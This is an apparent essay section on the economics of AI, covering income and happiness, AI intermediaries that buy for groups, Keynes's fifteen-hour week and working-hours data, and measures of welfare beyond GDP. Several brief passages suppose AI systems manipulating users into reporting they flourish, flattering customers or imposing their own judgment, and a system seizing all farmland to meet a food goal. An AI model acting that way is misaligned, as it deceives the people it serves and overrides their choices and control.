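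Researchers also disagree about whether more money stops making people happier above a certain income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness leveled off at around $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people at random moments how they felt, found no such limit. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalyzed the data together in 2023, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and found that happiness leveled off at around $100,000 only for roughly the least happy fifth of people. For most others, it kept rising with income.

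These comparisons within one country don't settle Easterlin's question, because a person who earns more than others has both more money and a higher position. Studies of lottery winners, who report being more satisfied with their lives for years afterward, have the same problem. Erzo Luttmer tried to separate the effects of money and position in 2005 and found that a rise in neighbors' earnings reduced Americans' happiness about as much as an equal fall in their own income. The comparisons between countries are better evidence that growth helps, but rich countries also tend to have better governments and health care.

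Even the more optimistic studies find that happiness rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, so an extra dollar adds less the more someone earns. Suppose AI adds $100,000 to an economy's yearly output. If the money goes to someone who earns $1 million, that person gains about a seventh of a doubling. If it is split equally among ten people who earn $20,000 each, each gains more than half a doubling, and together they gain about 40 times as much. The value of extra output therefore depends heavily on who gets it, whichever side is right about growth.

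### AI agents that buy for people

AI might help people buy what they want on reflection. Ann, for example, could ask an AI agent to close the app after ten videos. But an agent that learned only from her past behavior would make the same mistake as the party host. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent that simply follows people's expressed wishes will reinforce their impulses, while one that tries to infer their "true" values may impose its own guesses.

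A personal agent also can't free its owner from a collective trap. As long as a student's classmates are on TikTok, even a perfect agent might correctly advise her to stay.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* proposes that AI agents buy on behalf of large groups and pay suppliers according to how much they benefit people. The institute argues that separate personal agents would have too little bargaining power, since Google has no reason to negotiate a billion $20 contracts.

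The institute uses car repair to show how an intermediary would work. The intermediary would interview customers about what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good, and group those with similar needs. Repair shops would then bid for each group. A confident shop might ask for $200 if the car soon breaks down again and $600 if it still runs well after two years. A less confident shop might ask for $350 and $450. The intermediary would send more customers to shops with confident bids and good records, and arrange financing for shops while they wait to be paid.

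Some industries already pay for results. Airlines have maintenance contracts in which payment depends on whether planes can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay for patients' health instead of for each treatment. These results are fairly easy to measure. The institute hopes AI interviews can also measure results such as friendship or meaningful work. It planned a pilot for the summer of 2025 that would match 200 people with social events and pay the organizers.

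In principle, intermediaries could reduce two of the problems above. They wouldn't pay for the videos Ann regretted, and by signing up whole groups of friends, they could help people leave an app together. They would help less with positional goods, because only one family can have the best view no matter how the intermediaries pay the seller.

The hardest part is deciding who judges the benefit. The institute wants customers to describe it in their own terms, with audited nonprofit intermediaries competing for their business. But this would give sellers a new measure to exploit. The institute mentions repair shops bribing customers for good reviews. Similarly, an AI assistant whose maker earned more when users said they were flourishing could learn to persuade them that they were. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real help from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

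Some results also depend on the customer. One reader of the institute's proposal pointed out that a gym can't make its members show up. If its income depended on their health, it would have a reason to recruit people who were already fit.

Intermediaries could also become paternalistic. An intermediary might decide that Ben's piano was good for him and his video games weren't, and bargain accordingly. Ben could leave if he disagreed, but choosing an intermediary is itself a purchase, and an intermediary that flattered its customers might attract more of them than an honest one.

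Edelman and colleagues also mention higher taxes on economic activity that harms people or has little to do with them. Hayek objected to Galbraith's argument partly because he thought it would justify forcing people to spend their money on things somebody else approved of. A tax is easier to defend when people are in a collective trap, because they can't get what they want by acting alone. Even so, 40% of TikTok users in the experiment wouldn't have paid anything to shut the app down. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results most clearly support limits on design features that make people afraid of being left out. Those limits would keep the app available to people who enjoy it.

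## Why higher output has not brought Keynes's fifteen-hour week

People can also end up with more goods when they would have preferred more free time. A worker can choose to buy a better phone, but she usually can't work a shorter week unless her employer offers one. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. By then, he thought, people would have met most of the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbors have. They would still want some work to keep them occupied, but fifteen hours a week would be enough.

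### How the forecast turned out

Keynes was right that living standards would rise greatly. By 2022, US real GDP per person was 7.3 times its 1930 level, according to Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*. Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries, but *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) puts its GDP per person in 2011 at just over five times the 1931 level.

Keynes was wrong about the fifteen-hour week, which would come to 780 hours a year. Americans with jobs worked an average of 1,800 hours in 2025, or about 35 a week when spread over all 52 weeks, according to OECD figures in Financial News' *South Korea's annual working hours last year totaled 1,833* (2026). Germans worked the least of any OECD country, at 1,332 hours, or about 26 a week.

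Keynes's forecasts of higher output and a fifteen-hour week were also harder to achieve together than they look. British men worked about 48 hours a week in 1931. To produce eight times as much in 15 hours, they would have needed to produce about 26 times as much per hour. If Americans switched to a fifteen-hour week and still produced as much per hour as in 2022, their GDP per person would be only about three times its 1930 level, below Keynes's range. Americans therefore reached his output target partly by working more than fifteen hours a week.

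### Hours per worker, per person and per lifetime

Working hours have fallen a long way since the 19th century. The table shows average annual hours per worker. The figures up to 1980 come from *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005). Those for 2000 and 2010 are OECD figures from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), published by JILPT, a Japanese labor research institute. Those for 2025 are from Financial News.

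| Year | United States | Germany | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,096 | 3,284 | | |
| 1913 | 2,900 | 2,723 | | |
| 1950 | 2,008 | 2,372 | | |
| 1980 | 1,853 | 1,696 | | |
| 2000 | 1,880 | 1,465 | 1,821 | |
| 2010 | 1,810 | 1,425 | 1,733 | 2,163 |
| 2025 | 1,800 | 1,332 | 1,598 | 1,833 |

The 1870 and 1913 figures cover full-time production workers, while the later figures include part-time workers, so the table somewhat exaggerates the fall. JILPT also warns that the OECD figures are better for following one country over time than for comparing countries.

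More than four fifths of the American decline in working hours happened before 1950. Since 1980, American hours have fallen by about 3% and German hours by more than a fifth.

Hours per worker can fall even if people as a whole work just as much, if more of them have jobs. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, found that the average American worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to less than 38 in 2005. But many more women took paid jobs over that period, so hours per person of working age fell by only five or six a week. Among people aged 25 to 54, hours per person didn't fall at all. Young people did less paid work, but spent almost all of the time they gained in school.

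Ramey and Francis defined leisure as the hours left in a week after paid work, commuting, school, housework and personal care. Between 1900 and 2005, it rose by less than four hours a week for Americans aged 14 and over, but by 14 hours for those over 65.

Keynes's prediction looks more accurate when working hours are averaged over a lifetime. Crafts estimated that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work, or about 43 hours a week averaged over the rest of his life. By 2011, this had fallen to 22.8%, or about 26 hours a week. His expected time for leisure and housework rose by 58%, slightly more than the 52% a man would have gained each week if his working hours had fallen from 48 to 15. In Switzerland, according to Avenir Suisse's *The Figure*, a 20-year-old student today will work about 20 hours a week on average over a lifetime,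 while someone born in 1930 worked more than 40.

Most of the British gain in free time comes in retirement, which men can expect to last almost 12 years longer than in 1931, mainly because they live longer. This is a benefit, but it doesn't give a father more time with his children while they are growing up.

Crafts points out that long retirements also help keep the working week long, because people have to pay for them. Without interest, someone who works for 45 years and is retired for five needs to save a tenth of her pay to keep her spending steady. If she is retired for 15 years, she needs to save a quarter.

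### Why studies of leisure disagree

How much Americans' leisure has changed since the 1960s depends on what counts as leisure. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) used surveys in which people recorded how they spent a day, and found that leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women between 1965 and 2003. An earlier version of the paper (Aguiar and Hurst, 2006) compared this increase to an extra five to ten weeks of vacation a year.

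Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, reexamined the same surveys and found a gain of only one to four hours for men and three to five for women. Much of the difference came from how meals and breaks at work were classified. Aguiar and Hurst had counted them as work in the early surveys, but the 2003 survey recorded them as eating and drinking, which most of their measures treat as leisure. Someone who took the same lunch break in both years would therefore seem to have gained free time. When meals and breaks were left out in every year, paid work fell by 2.2 hours a week instead of 4.5.

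Yard work caused a similar problem, because the 2003 survey lumped raking leaves together with gardening. Ramey also disagreed with Aguiar and Hurst about child care, which they counted as leisure in some of their measures. Ramey used ratings from 1985, in which Americans scored their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Playing with children scored 8.8 and basic child care 6.4, while paid work scored 7. So Ramey counted play as leisure and most other child care as housework.

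Ramey's corrections for lunch and yard work seem right, because they remove changes that came from the survey categories rather than from how people spent their time. How to count child care is more a matter of judgment. In both studies, less educated people gained the most leisure, but some of that may be time without a job, and these surveys don't show whether people wanted it.

### Higher pay pulls in two directions

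Suppose Ann earns $20 an hour, works 40 hours a week, and then her wage doubles. She could now earn her old income of $800 in 20 hours. Being richer makes her want more of most things, including free time (the income effect). But an hour off now costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect).

Keynes in effect assumed that the income effect would be much stronger than the substitution effect. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) found that it is only slightly stronger. Across 25 countries, average hours per person fell by a little under half a percent a year between 1870 and 1998. The postwar United States was an exception, as hours per person stayed flat while more women took jobs.

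They also worked out what preferences people must have for hours to fall and the economy to grow, each at a steady rate. In their formula, hours are proportional to productivity raised to the power −*ν*, and they consider 0.2 a reasonable value for *ν*. Productivity growth of 2% a year then reduces hours by about 0.4% a year. When productivity doubles, hours fall by 13% and consumption rises by 74%. Ann would cut her week from 40 hours to about 35 and spend about $1,390.

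Keynes would have made a better forecast with the formula, by which an eightfold rise in productivity cuts a 48-hour week to about 32 hours. To get from today's hours to fifteen, Americans would need productivity to rise about 65-fold, and by then they would be consuming 28 times as much as they do now. The table shows how many years this would take at different growth rates if wages kept up with productivity.

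| Yearly productivity growth | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 211 | 135 |
| 5% | 86 | 55 |
| 10% | 44 | 28 |
| 20% | 23 | 15 |

AI could therefore bring the fifteen-hour week within a lifetime even if people's preferences stayed the same. But the calculation extrapolates far beyond the slow growth it is based on, and wages might not rise in an economy growing at 20% a year. Boppart and Krusell also assume that workers chose their hours. Their formula fits the record, but it would fit equally well if people were working more than they wanted to and their hours fell slightly each year.

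### Do people just want more things?

The simplest explanation for long hours is that people prefer goods to free time. Keynes may have underestimated how many new things people would want, such as air travel and antibiotics.

Lottery wins are a useful test of the income effect because they make people richer without changing their hourly pay. David Cesarini and colleagues reported in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize. Most winners evidently didn't want to give up much work, though some may have had employers who wouldn't let them work less.

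Surveys of the hours people want to work mostly support this explanation too. The International Social Survey Programme has asked workers in many countries to choose among longer hours with more pay, shorter hours with less pay, and no change. Most choose no change, and Americans who want a change choose longer hours more often than shorter ones.

But the answers depend on the question. When the EU agency Eurofound asked European workers in 2015 how many hours they would like to work, taking into account the need to earn a living, those who wanted fewer hours outnumbered those who wanted more by about two to one. People also get used to the hours they have. If most Germans and most Americans are content with very different hours, we can't tell from their contentment which hours are better.

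### Status, inequality and long-hours contests

Keynes thought that the desire to feel superior to other people might be insatiable, because the standard rises with everyone's income. If people work long hours mainly to keep up with each other, they are in a collective trap like the students on TikTok. In the Harvard survey described earlier, far more people cared about out-earning others than about getting more vacation than them. This suggests that competition for status pushes people toward income and away from free time.

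The historical evidence on whether inequality leads to longer working hours is mixed. Huberman and Minns compared hours with wage inequality between 1870 and 1900. Greater inequality went with longer hours in the United States and Canada but with shorter hours in Belgium, Denmark, Britain and Italy. In France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden there was no clear relationship. So status and inequality might help explain why Americans work so much, but the pattern doesn't hold in every country.

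Employers can create a similar trap. Suppose ten young lawyers compete for one partnership, and the firm promotes whoever works the longest. If all of them go from 50 hours a week to 60, each still has one chance in ten. When Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor surveyed lawyers like these in the 1990s, most said they would rather have slightly shorter hours at the same pay than a raise. That is good evidence that people work more than they want to, but only in jobs where long hours lead to promotion.

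Contests like this may have spread among professionals. Crafts reports that highly educated men in Britain did more paid work in 2014 than in 1974. They worked less than men with little education in 1974, but more by 2014.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a broader claim, that competition systematically keeps gains in productivity from making workers better off, and extends it to AI. If one firm lets its staff go home early and its rival uses the time to produce more, the rival may take its customers. But competition evidently leaves countries a lot of room to choose how much to work, since German and American firms compete in many of the same markets and Germans work about 470 fewer hours a year than Americans.

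### Taxes, unions and holidays

The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that Europeans work less than Americans because high taxes reduce the reward for working. If he is right, some Europeans would choose less leisure under lower taxes. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote replied in 2005 that labor regulation and unions explain most of the difference. European unions in declining industries had campaigned for shorter hours under the slogan "work less, work all."

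Huberman and Minns found that the difference began too early for modern taxes or unions to be its original cause. Germans already had 18 days off a year in 1900, compared with five for Americans. By 2000 Germans had 42.5 and Americans 20, and those extra days accounted for 45% of the gap in annual hours between the two countries.

Their own explanation, which they describe as speculative, is that workers in the New World lived closer to their jobs. A day off saves a trip to work, so it is worth more to someone with a long commute. With shorter commutes, Americans could more easily work many short days. This explanation is hard to test.

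Politics may have mattered before 1913 as well. European countries where voter turnout rose more tended to cut hours more. Huberman and Minns estimate that if Dutch turnout had matched France's in 1880, the Dutch working week would have been about two hours shorter, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (Henning, 2019) uses New Zealand's history to dispute their argument against using government policy to shorten hours in the New World.

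South Korea is a more recent case. Its annual working hours fell from 2,163 in 2010 to 1,833 in 2025, and Financial News partly credits the 52-hour weekly limit that took effect in 2018. But hours fell by about 21 a year between 2010 and 2017 and by about 23 a year afterward, so the limit doesn't seem to have sped up the decline much, though it may have kept it going.

Laws like this can give people what they want if they would like to work less, but only if others do too. A Friday off is worth more when friends and family have it too, and a lawyer can go home earlier without losing a partnership to her rivals if they must do the same. In 2017, Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee reported on earlier laws in Japan and South Korea that made employers pay overtime after fewer hours. Life satisfaction seemed to rise among the workers most likely to be affected. Such laws could still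 hurt someone who needs the overtime pay.

### Entertainment and the value of work

Cheaper entertainment should make people work less, because free time becomes more fun and costs less. Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel estimated that falling recreation prices explain much of the decline in working hours across OECD countries. Aguiar, Hurst and two coauthors found that better video games helped explain why young American men were working less.

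So entertainment can't explain why hours stayed long, and without it they might have been even longer. Entertainment may also give people free time without giving them what they want. A man who works less because he loves games has gained something, but if he plays far longer than he means to, he is in the same position as Ann with her videos.

Some people keep working because they like it. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, defends Keynes's view that people need things to do. Most people seem to like their jobs more than housework but less than their free time. In the 1985 ratings that Ramey used, paid work scored 7 for enjoyment, compared with 4.8 for laundry, 4.9 for cleaning the house, 7.8 for watching television and 9.2 for playing sports.

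Keynes thought three hours a day would satisfy most people's need for work, and some evidence supports this. In 2019 Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used data on more than 70,000 British people to study how mental health changes when someone without a job finds one. About eight hours of work a week brought most of the benefit, and longer hours added little. People who take jobs with short hours may differ from people who take full-time ones, but the study is still some evidence against the idea that people need 35 hours of work a week to be content.

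### The four-day-week trials

The largest study so far of four-day-week trials, published by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, followed nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organizations in six countries for six months. The organizations shortened hours without cutting pay, after spending about eight weeks looking for ways to save time, such as dropping meetings.

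The working week fell by about five hours on average. Employees reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction and better health, while staff at 12 companies that kept their usual hours reported no similar improvement. People whose own hours fell by eight or more reported the largest improvements.

The organizations volunteered, though, so they probably expected a shorter week to succeed. The researchers didn't choose the comparison companies at random, and employees who wanted to keep their day off had a reason to report that things were going well. Six months may also be too short for the novelty to wear off.

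Nobody in the trials had to give up income, either. The trials are good evidence that people like more free time at the same pay, but they don't show how much pay people would give up for it. Firms also can't keep cutting hours this way indefinitely. Getting from 40 hours to about fifteen would take four or five cuts of 20%, and after four of them people would have to work almost two and a half times as fast to get the same amount done. A firm can save time by canceling useless meetings only once, so further cuts would require better machines.

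### What workers do with the time AI saves

AI could be one of those machines, but so far workers seem to have taken only a little of the time it saves as leisure. In a US survey from November 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that workers who used generative AI thought it had saved them 5.4% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.

In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared a survey of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Users of AI chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time, but the records showed no noticeable change in their hours or pay. More than 80% of the users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or had more leisure time.

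The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomized experiment with about 7,000 office workers at 66 firms, which Eleanor Dillon and colleagues published in 2025. Some workers got an AI tool built into their email and other office software. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers didn't find that they took on more tasks. So AI may have given some people more free time in the evenings, though their official working day was no shorter.

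Two other studies found longer working days. In a 2025 paper, Wei Jiang and colleagues estimated from American time diaries that after ChatGPT's release, people in the occupations most exposed to generative AI worked about three more hours a week relative to others, and had less leisure. The study wasn't an experiment, and those occupations also changed in other ways after the pandemic. In 2026, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye described what they observed over eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI worked faster, took on more kinds of work and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study covered only one company, in an industry known for long hours.

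National figures don't show a shift to leisure either. Average hours were almost the same in 2025 as in 2024 in the United States and Germany. They fell by 32 hours in South Korea, continuing a long decline. They also fell by 19 hours in Japan, after rising slightly since 2020, but one year's change is weak evidence of a shift. In most of these studies, AI helped with parts of a job and employers still set the hours. An employee who finishes early usually can't go home, so her employer gets the time she saves unless she can bargain for it or hide it.

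### If there is no work left to share

The historical record comes from economies that needed workers. Hours fell because higher wages let people afford to work less, or because workers had enough power to demand shorter hours. Under full automation, people might have neither wages nor bargaining power. Without wages, Boppart and Krusell's formula would no longer apply, because people would give up no pay by taking an hour off.

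Statistics on hours per worker could also miss the change. If half of all workers lost their jobs and the rest kept working 35 hours a week, hours per worker would stay at 35. Hours per person would fall by half, but that figure wouldn't show whether the people without jobs were living on dividends or couldn't pay their rent.

Short hours have sometimes been a sign of hardship. Huberman and Minns estimate that Americans worked an average of 1,756 hours in 1938, less than in 2025. Employers had too little work to offer during the Depression, and the government had encouraged them to spread it among more people. By 1950 the average was back above 2,000 hours. Unemployed people today have even more free time, and they are usually much less satisfied with their lives than their lost income alone would explain.

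Keynes called unemployment caused by new technology "only a temporary phase of maladjustment." He expected that people would eventually share the remaining work as widely as possible and everyone would be well off, but he didn't explain who would own the machines or how people with little work would get their income. He worried more that people wouldn't know what to do with their free time. He thought the idle rich of his day had mostly "failed disastrously" at leisure.

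Retired people today have done better than Keynes feared. Crafts notes that leisure in retirement contributes to the high life satisfaction of older people. But retired people have pensions or savings, and they usually expected to stop working. Someone who loses her job to a machine and owns no share of the machine would have as much free time as a retired person, but would lack the income that makes free time enjoyable.

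## Measuring welfare rather than output

GDP, like average working hours, doesn't show whether someone who loses her job to a machine can still live well. Economists have known since the first national accounts that output is an incomplete measure of how people are doing. AI could make it a worse measure in two opposite ways, because GDP includes machines that never benefit anyone and leaves out much of what people get for free or nearly free.

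### What GDP leaves in and what it leaves out

The loop between the mine and the robot maker is an example of the first problem.

For the second problem, suppose a family used to pay a lawyer $150 for a simple will and now gets one from an AI system for 50 cents. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*, an article in an industry newsletter, explains why statisticians might miss the family's gain. They should record a big fall in the price of wills, but legal work has no standard unit, so they survey law firms about their fees. If the simple cases have gone to AI, firms are left with the expensive ones, and legal prices seem to have risen. Since spending on lawyers has fallen, the statistics then show less legal work, even though people have as many wills as before.

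SemiAnalysis also argues that if a company stops buying a $10,000 personnel service and does the work itself with $10 worth of AI, GDP falls by $9,990. That is wrong if the company's own sales stay the same. The service was an input, so the $9,990 moves from the supplier's value added to the company's profit. GDP misses the gains from cheap AI mainly when they go to households, either directly or through lower prices that statisticians don't notice.

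### How GDP became a goal

In a 1934 report to Congress, Simon Kuznets and his team presented the first detailed US national income accounts. He warned in the report that nobody could infer a nation's welfare from its income, because the total didn't show how income was distributed or how hard and unpleasant the work had been. He later wanted to exclude weapons, most advertising and much financial speculation from national income, because he thought they did people little good.

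Kuznets lost that argument during the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know how many weapons the economy could produce without crippling civilian industry. Philipsen (2015), in *GDP's Wicked Spell*, credits GDP with helping to end the Depression and win the war, but argues that after 1945 it turned from a measure into a goal. In 1961 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set its members a joint target of raising output by 50% in ten years. China's government has long set yearly growth targets and promoted local officials partly for meeting them. In 2018 Binhai, a district of Tianjin, admitted that its 2016 GDP was about a third lower than it had reported.

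### When net product does track welfare

In 1976 the economist Martin Weitzman gave the best theoretical reason to treat net product as a measure of welfare. Suppose people own $1,000 worth of machines that earn 5% a year after wear and tear, so net product is $50. They can consume all of it or save some to buy more machines. The last column shows what all their future consumption is worth today, discounted at 5% a year.

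| Share of income saved | Consumption at the start | Yearly growth | Value today of all future consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | 0% | $1,000 |
| 40% | $30 | 2% | $1,000 |
| 90% | $5 | 4.5% | $1,000 |
| 100% | $0 | 5% | $0 |

In the first three rows, future consumption is worth as much as $50 a year forever, which is equal to the net product. Weitzman proved that this holds much more generally. Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives the intuition: the consumption in net product measures how well people live now, and the investment measures how much their consumption can grow.

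The theorem doesn't cover the last row, the robot loop. *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) lists the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the discounted value of the capital stock must shrink toward zero in the distant future. If people save everything, the machines multiply as fast as discounting reduces their value, so the condition fails. Net product is therefore a good guide to future consumption only if we already know that the consumption will happen.

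The theorem also requires competitive markets, a constant rate of return and accounts that include every kind of capital, including natural resources. The most restrictive condition is that technology doesn't improve by itself. Weitzman and Löfgren estimated that ordinary technical progress made the US economy's future consumption worth about 40% more than its net product indicated. If progress were twice as fast and nothing else in their formula changed, the correction would be about 200%. Faster progress would probably also raise interest rates, which would reduce the correction. But net product could still badly underestimate what people will be able to consume if AI is improving quickly.

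Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, rejects net product as an index of welfare and prefers comprehensive wealth. This is the value of all of an economy's capital assets at shadow prices. The shadow price of a robot is what one more robot would add to people's well-being, now or later. A robot that only ever builds robots for other robots has a shadow price of zero, whatever another company would pay for it. In principle, this solves the problem of machines producing only for each other, but somebody has to estimate the shadow prices, and market prices won't help.

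The 2025 System of National Accounts puts more emphasis on net product. It also treats data as an asset and calls for AI to be shown separately within software. Most countries will adopt the new rules around 2029 or 2030. The rules will make it easier to see how much of an economy's investment only replaces worn-out equipment, but not whether the rest will ever serve anyone, since the growing robot loop also has a positive net product.

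### Consumption, leisure and length of life

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, built a measure that starts from what people consume. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether that person will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or dead at 40. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States exactly as attractive. That fraction, *λ*, is the country's consumption-equivalent welfare. In the simplest version,

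log *λ* = *u*(*e* − *e*₀)/*e*₀ + log(*c*/*c*₀) + [*v*(*l*) − *v*(*l*₀)] − ½(*σ*² − *σ*₀²).

The subscript 0 marks the American figures. The first term is the difference in life expectancy *e*, multiplied by the value *u* of a year of life. The second compares average consumption *c*, and the third compares the value *v* of leisure *l*. The last subtracts a penalty for inequality, where *σ* is the spread of log consumption across people. Inequality matters because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

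France's GDP per person in 2005 was 67% of the American level. The table adds one difference at a time, using the more detailed version of the formula that Jones and Klenow applied to household surveys.

| What the comparison includes | France as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67% |
| Smaller share of GDP consumed | 58% |
| Longer lives (80.1 years against 77.4) | 67% |
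| Shorter hours (535 a year per person against 877) | 73% |
| More equal consumption | 81% |
| More equal working hours | 92% |

By this measure, the average French person was almost as well off as the average American while producing a third less. China's income per person in the 2004 survey was about 10% of the American level, but its welfare was about 6%. High investment was a large part of the reason. China consumed a smaller share of its GDP than the United States did, which reduced its welfare by about 27%. Jones and Klenow note that such investment can raise consumption later, as long as it hasn't passed the golden rule level, which maximizes long-run consumption.

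The result depends on the dollar value assigned to life. The paper values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $6 million, which makes a 1% longer life in France worth about as much as 4% more consumption. It leaves out illness, the environment, crime and political freedom, and values everything using a single set of preferences. It also counts all time not spent working as leisure, even for unemployed people.

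### Paying people to give up AI

Jones and Klenow base consumption on household spending, so their measure still misses free services. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposed estimating the value of such services by regularly offering large numbers of people money to give them up. The resulting measure is called GDP-B, where B stands for benefits.

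Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used this method for AI chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for an amount chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average amount users would need to give up the tools for a month. Multiplying this by the number of users and by 12 gives the yearly consumer surplus.

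| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. That is about 0.6% of US GDP. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

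The large gap between the average and the median is a reason for caution. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up every AI tool for about $11 a month. For 2024, slides by Collis show that 44% would have done it for $1. The total depends mostly on the users who value the tools most. About 12% refused even $500, and because the calculation values each refusal at $500, they account for about half of the $124.50 average. Raising the cap to $1,000 could increase the average by as much as $60. The researchers rightly call the cap conservative, but it also makes the total depend heavily on a number they chose.

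The offers were also hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they were really going to lose access or get the money. The researchers point out that this bias probably affects each survey similarly, so the growth is more reliable than the level. About half of the users also used AI at work, so part of what they would miss is probably output or pay that GDP already includes.

A deeper problem is that the method has each person consider quitting alone, which made TikTok look valuable even to students who wanted everyone to quit. If people use AI partly because classmates or coworkers would otherwise get ahead of them, the method will count some of that pressure as a benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their work is not a full welfare analysis because it leaves out effects such as addiction, lost expertise and faster science.

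Even with these problems, the estimates are good evidence that GDP misses something substantial. The main AI companies earned only about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, according to the forecast the paper uses. The surplus for American users would be that small only if they valued the tools at less than a tenth of what they reported.

### Asking people how they are

Surveys can measure welfare without using prices. Since 2011, Britain's statistics office has asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. Since 2021, the British Treasury has let officials value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year at about £13,000 when they compare projects.

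People's ratings of their own lives capture loneliness, fear of losing a job and other things that aren't bought or sold. But the ratings can shift for trivial reasons. Angus Deaton found that asking Americans about politics first lowered their ratings by almost as much as being unemployed did. The scale also stops at 10, so people whose lives keep improving may start to use the numbers differently.

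Since 1990 the United Nations has published a Human Development Index that averages income, life expectancy and education. The economist Martin Ravallion called indices of this kind "mashups," because economics doesn't determine how many years of school are worth a year of life. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments agreed to look for a small set of indicators to use alongside GDP. In 2025 the UN appointed an expert group to recommend them, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. Governments will still have to agree on the list, and each has reason to prefer indicators on which it does well.

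### Proposals for an economy with advanced AI

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think that growth is the wrong aim for rich countries, so a better measure of it isn't enough. They argue that AI systems built in an economy devoted to endless growth will probably pursue growth too, possibly at humanity's expense.

O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximizing with "satisficing," which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They use economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut as a guide. Its inner ring marks the least that people need in areas such as health, education and income, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take. The aim is for people to live between the two. To keep the economy inside the outer ring, they propose high taxes on environmental damage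 and caps on resource use, including the energy that data centers use.

They also want AI to do the work that people dislike. They compared 417 occupations and found that, by estimates from 2013, automation mostly threatened jobs people found unsatisfying. By estimates from 2023, that pattern had weakened or even reversed. They would therefore rather use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a socially useful job than to pay a basic income, which they fear would leave people without purpose.

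The caps are the strongest part of the proposal. A limit on energy would slow the robot loop no matter who owned it or how statisticians classified its output. But a cap makes energy scarcer, and if the government sells permits to the highest bidder, machine companies could outbid families. The government would have to reserve a share for people.

The argument about what goals AI systems will have is weaker. AI companies want to make money, but they train their systems to do tasks and to satisfy users and graders, not to raise GDP. Minimum standards also wouldn't necessarily make a powerful system safe. A system told to make sure everyone has enough food might take control of all the farmland to guarantee the supply.

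Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would keep GDP but make it the first of five layers of national accounts:

1. GDP and the usual figures for income, finance and government budgets.
2. A profile of how people are doing, covering health, money, relationships, meaning and the environment, as well as their control over their own lives.
3. An account of who gains and who loses, and whether anybody has fallen below a basic minimum.
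4. An "AI Conversion Account," which traces whether AI investment has led to lasting improvements in people's lives.
5. A balance sheet of risks and of stocks such as knowledge, trust and natural resources.

Governments would publish the layers side by side, so that a gain in one couldn't hide a loss in another. Ruan gives the example of two companies that use the same AI to halve the human hours they need. One lays people off and gives the gains to shareholders. The other shortens the working week, shares profits and retrains its staff. Their productivity and profits look alike, but they would score very differently on the second and third layers.

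The fourth layer is the most useful addition, because no existing account connects investment with what people eventually get from it. It would also be the hardest to produce, since statisticians would have to estimate how people would have lived without the investment and decide how long to wait before concluding that it had failed. Ruan describes the accounts in words and leaves the numbers and formulas to later work.

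### The case for growth

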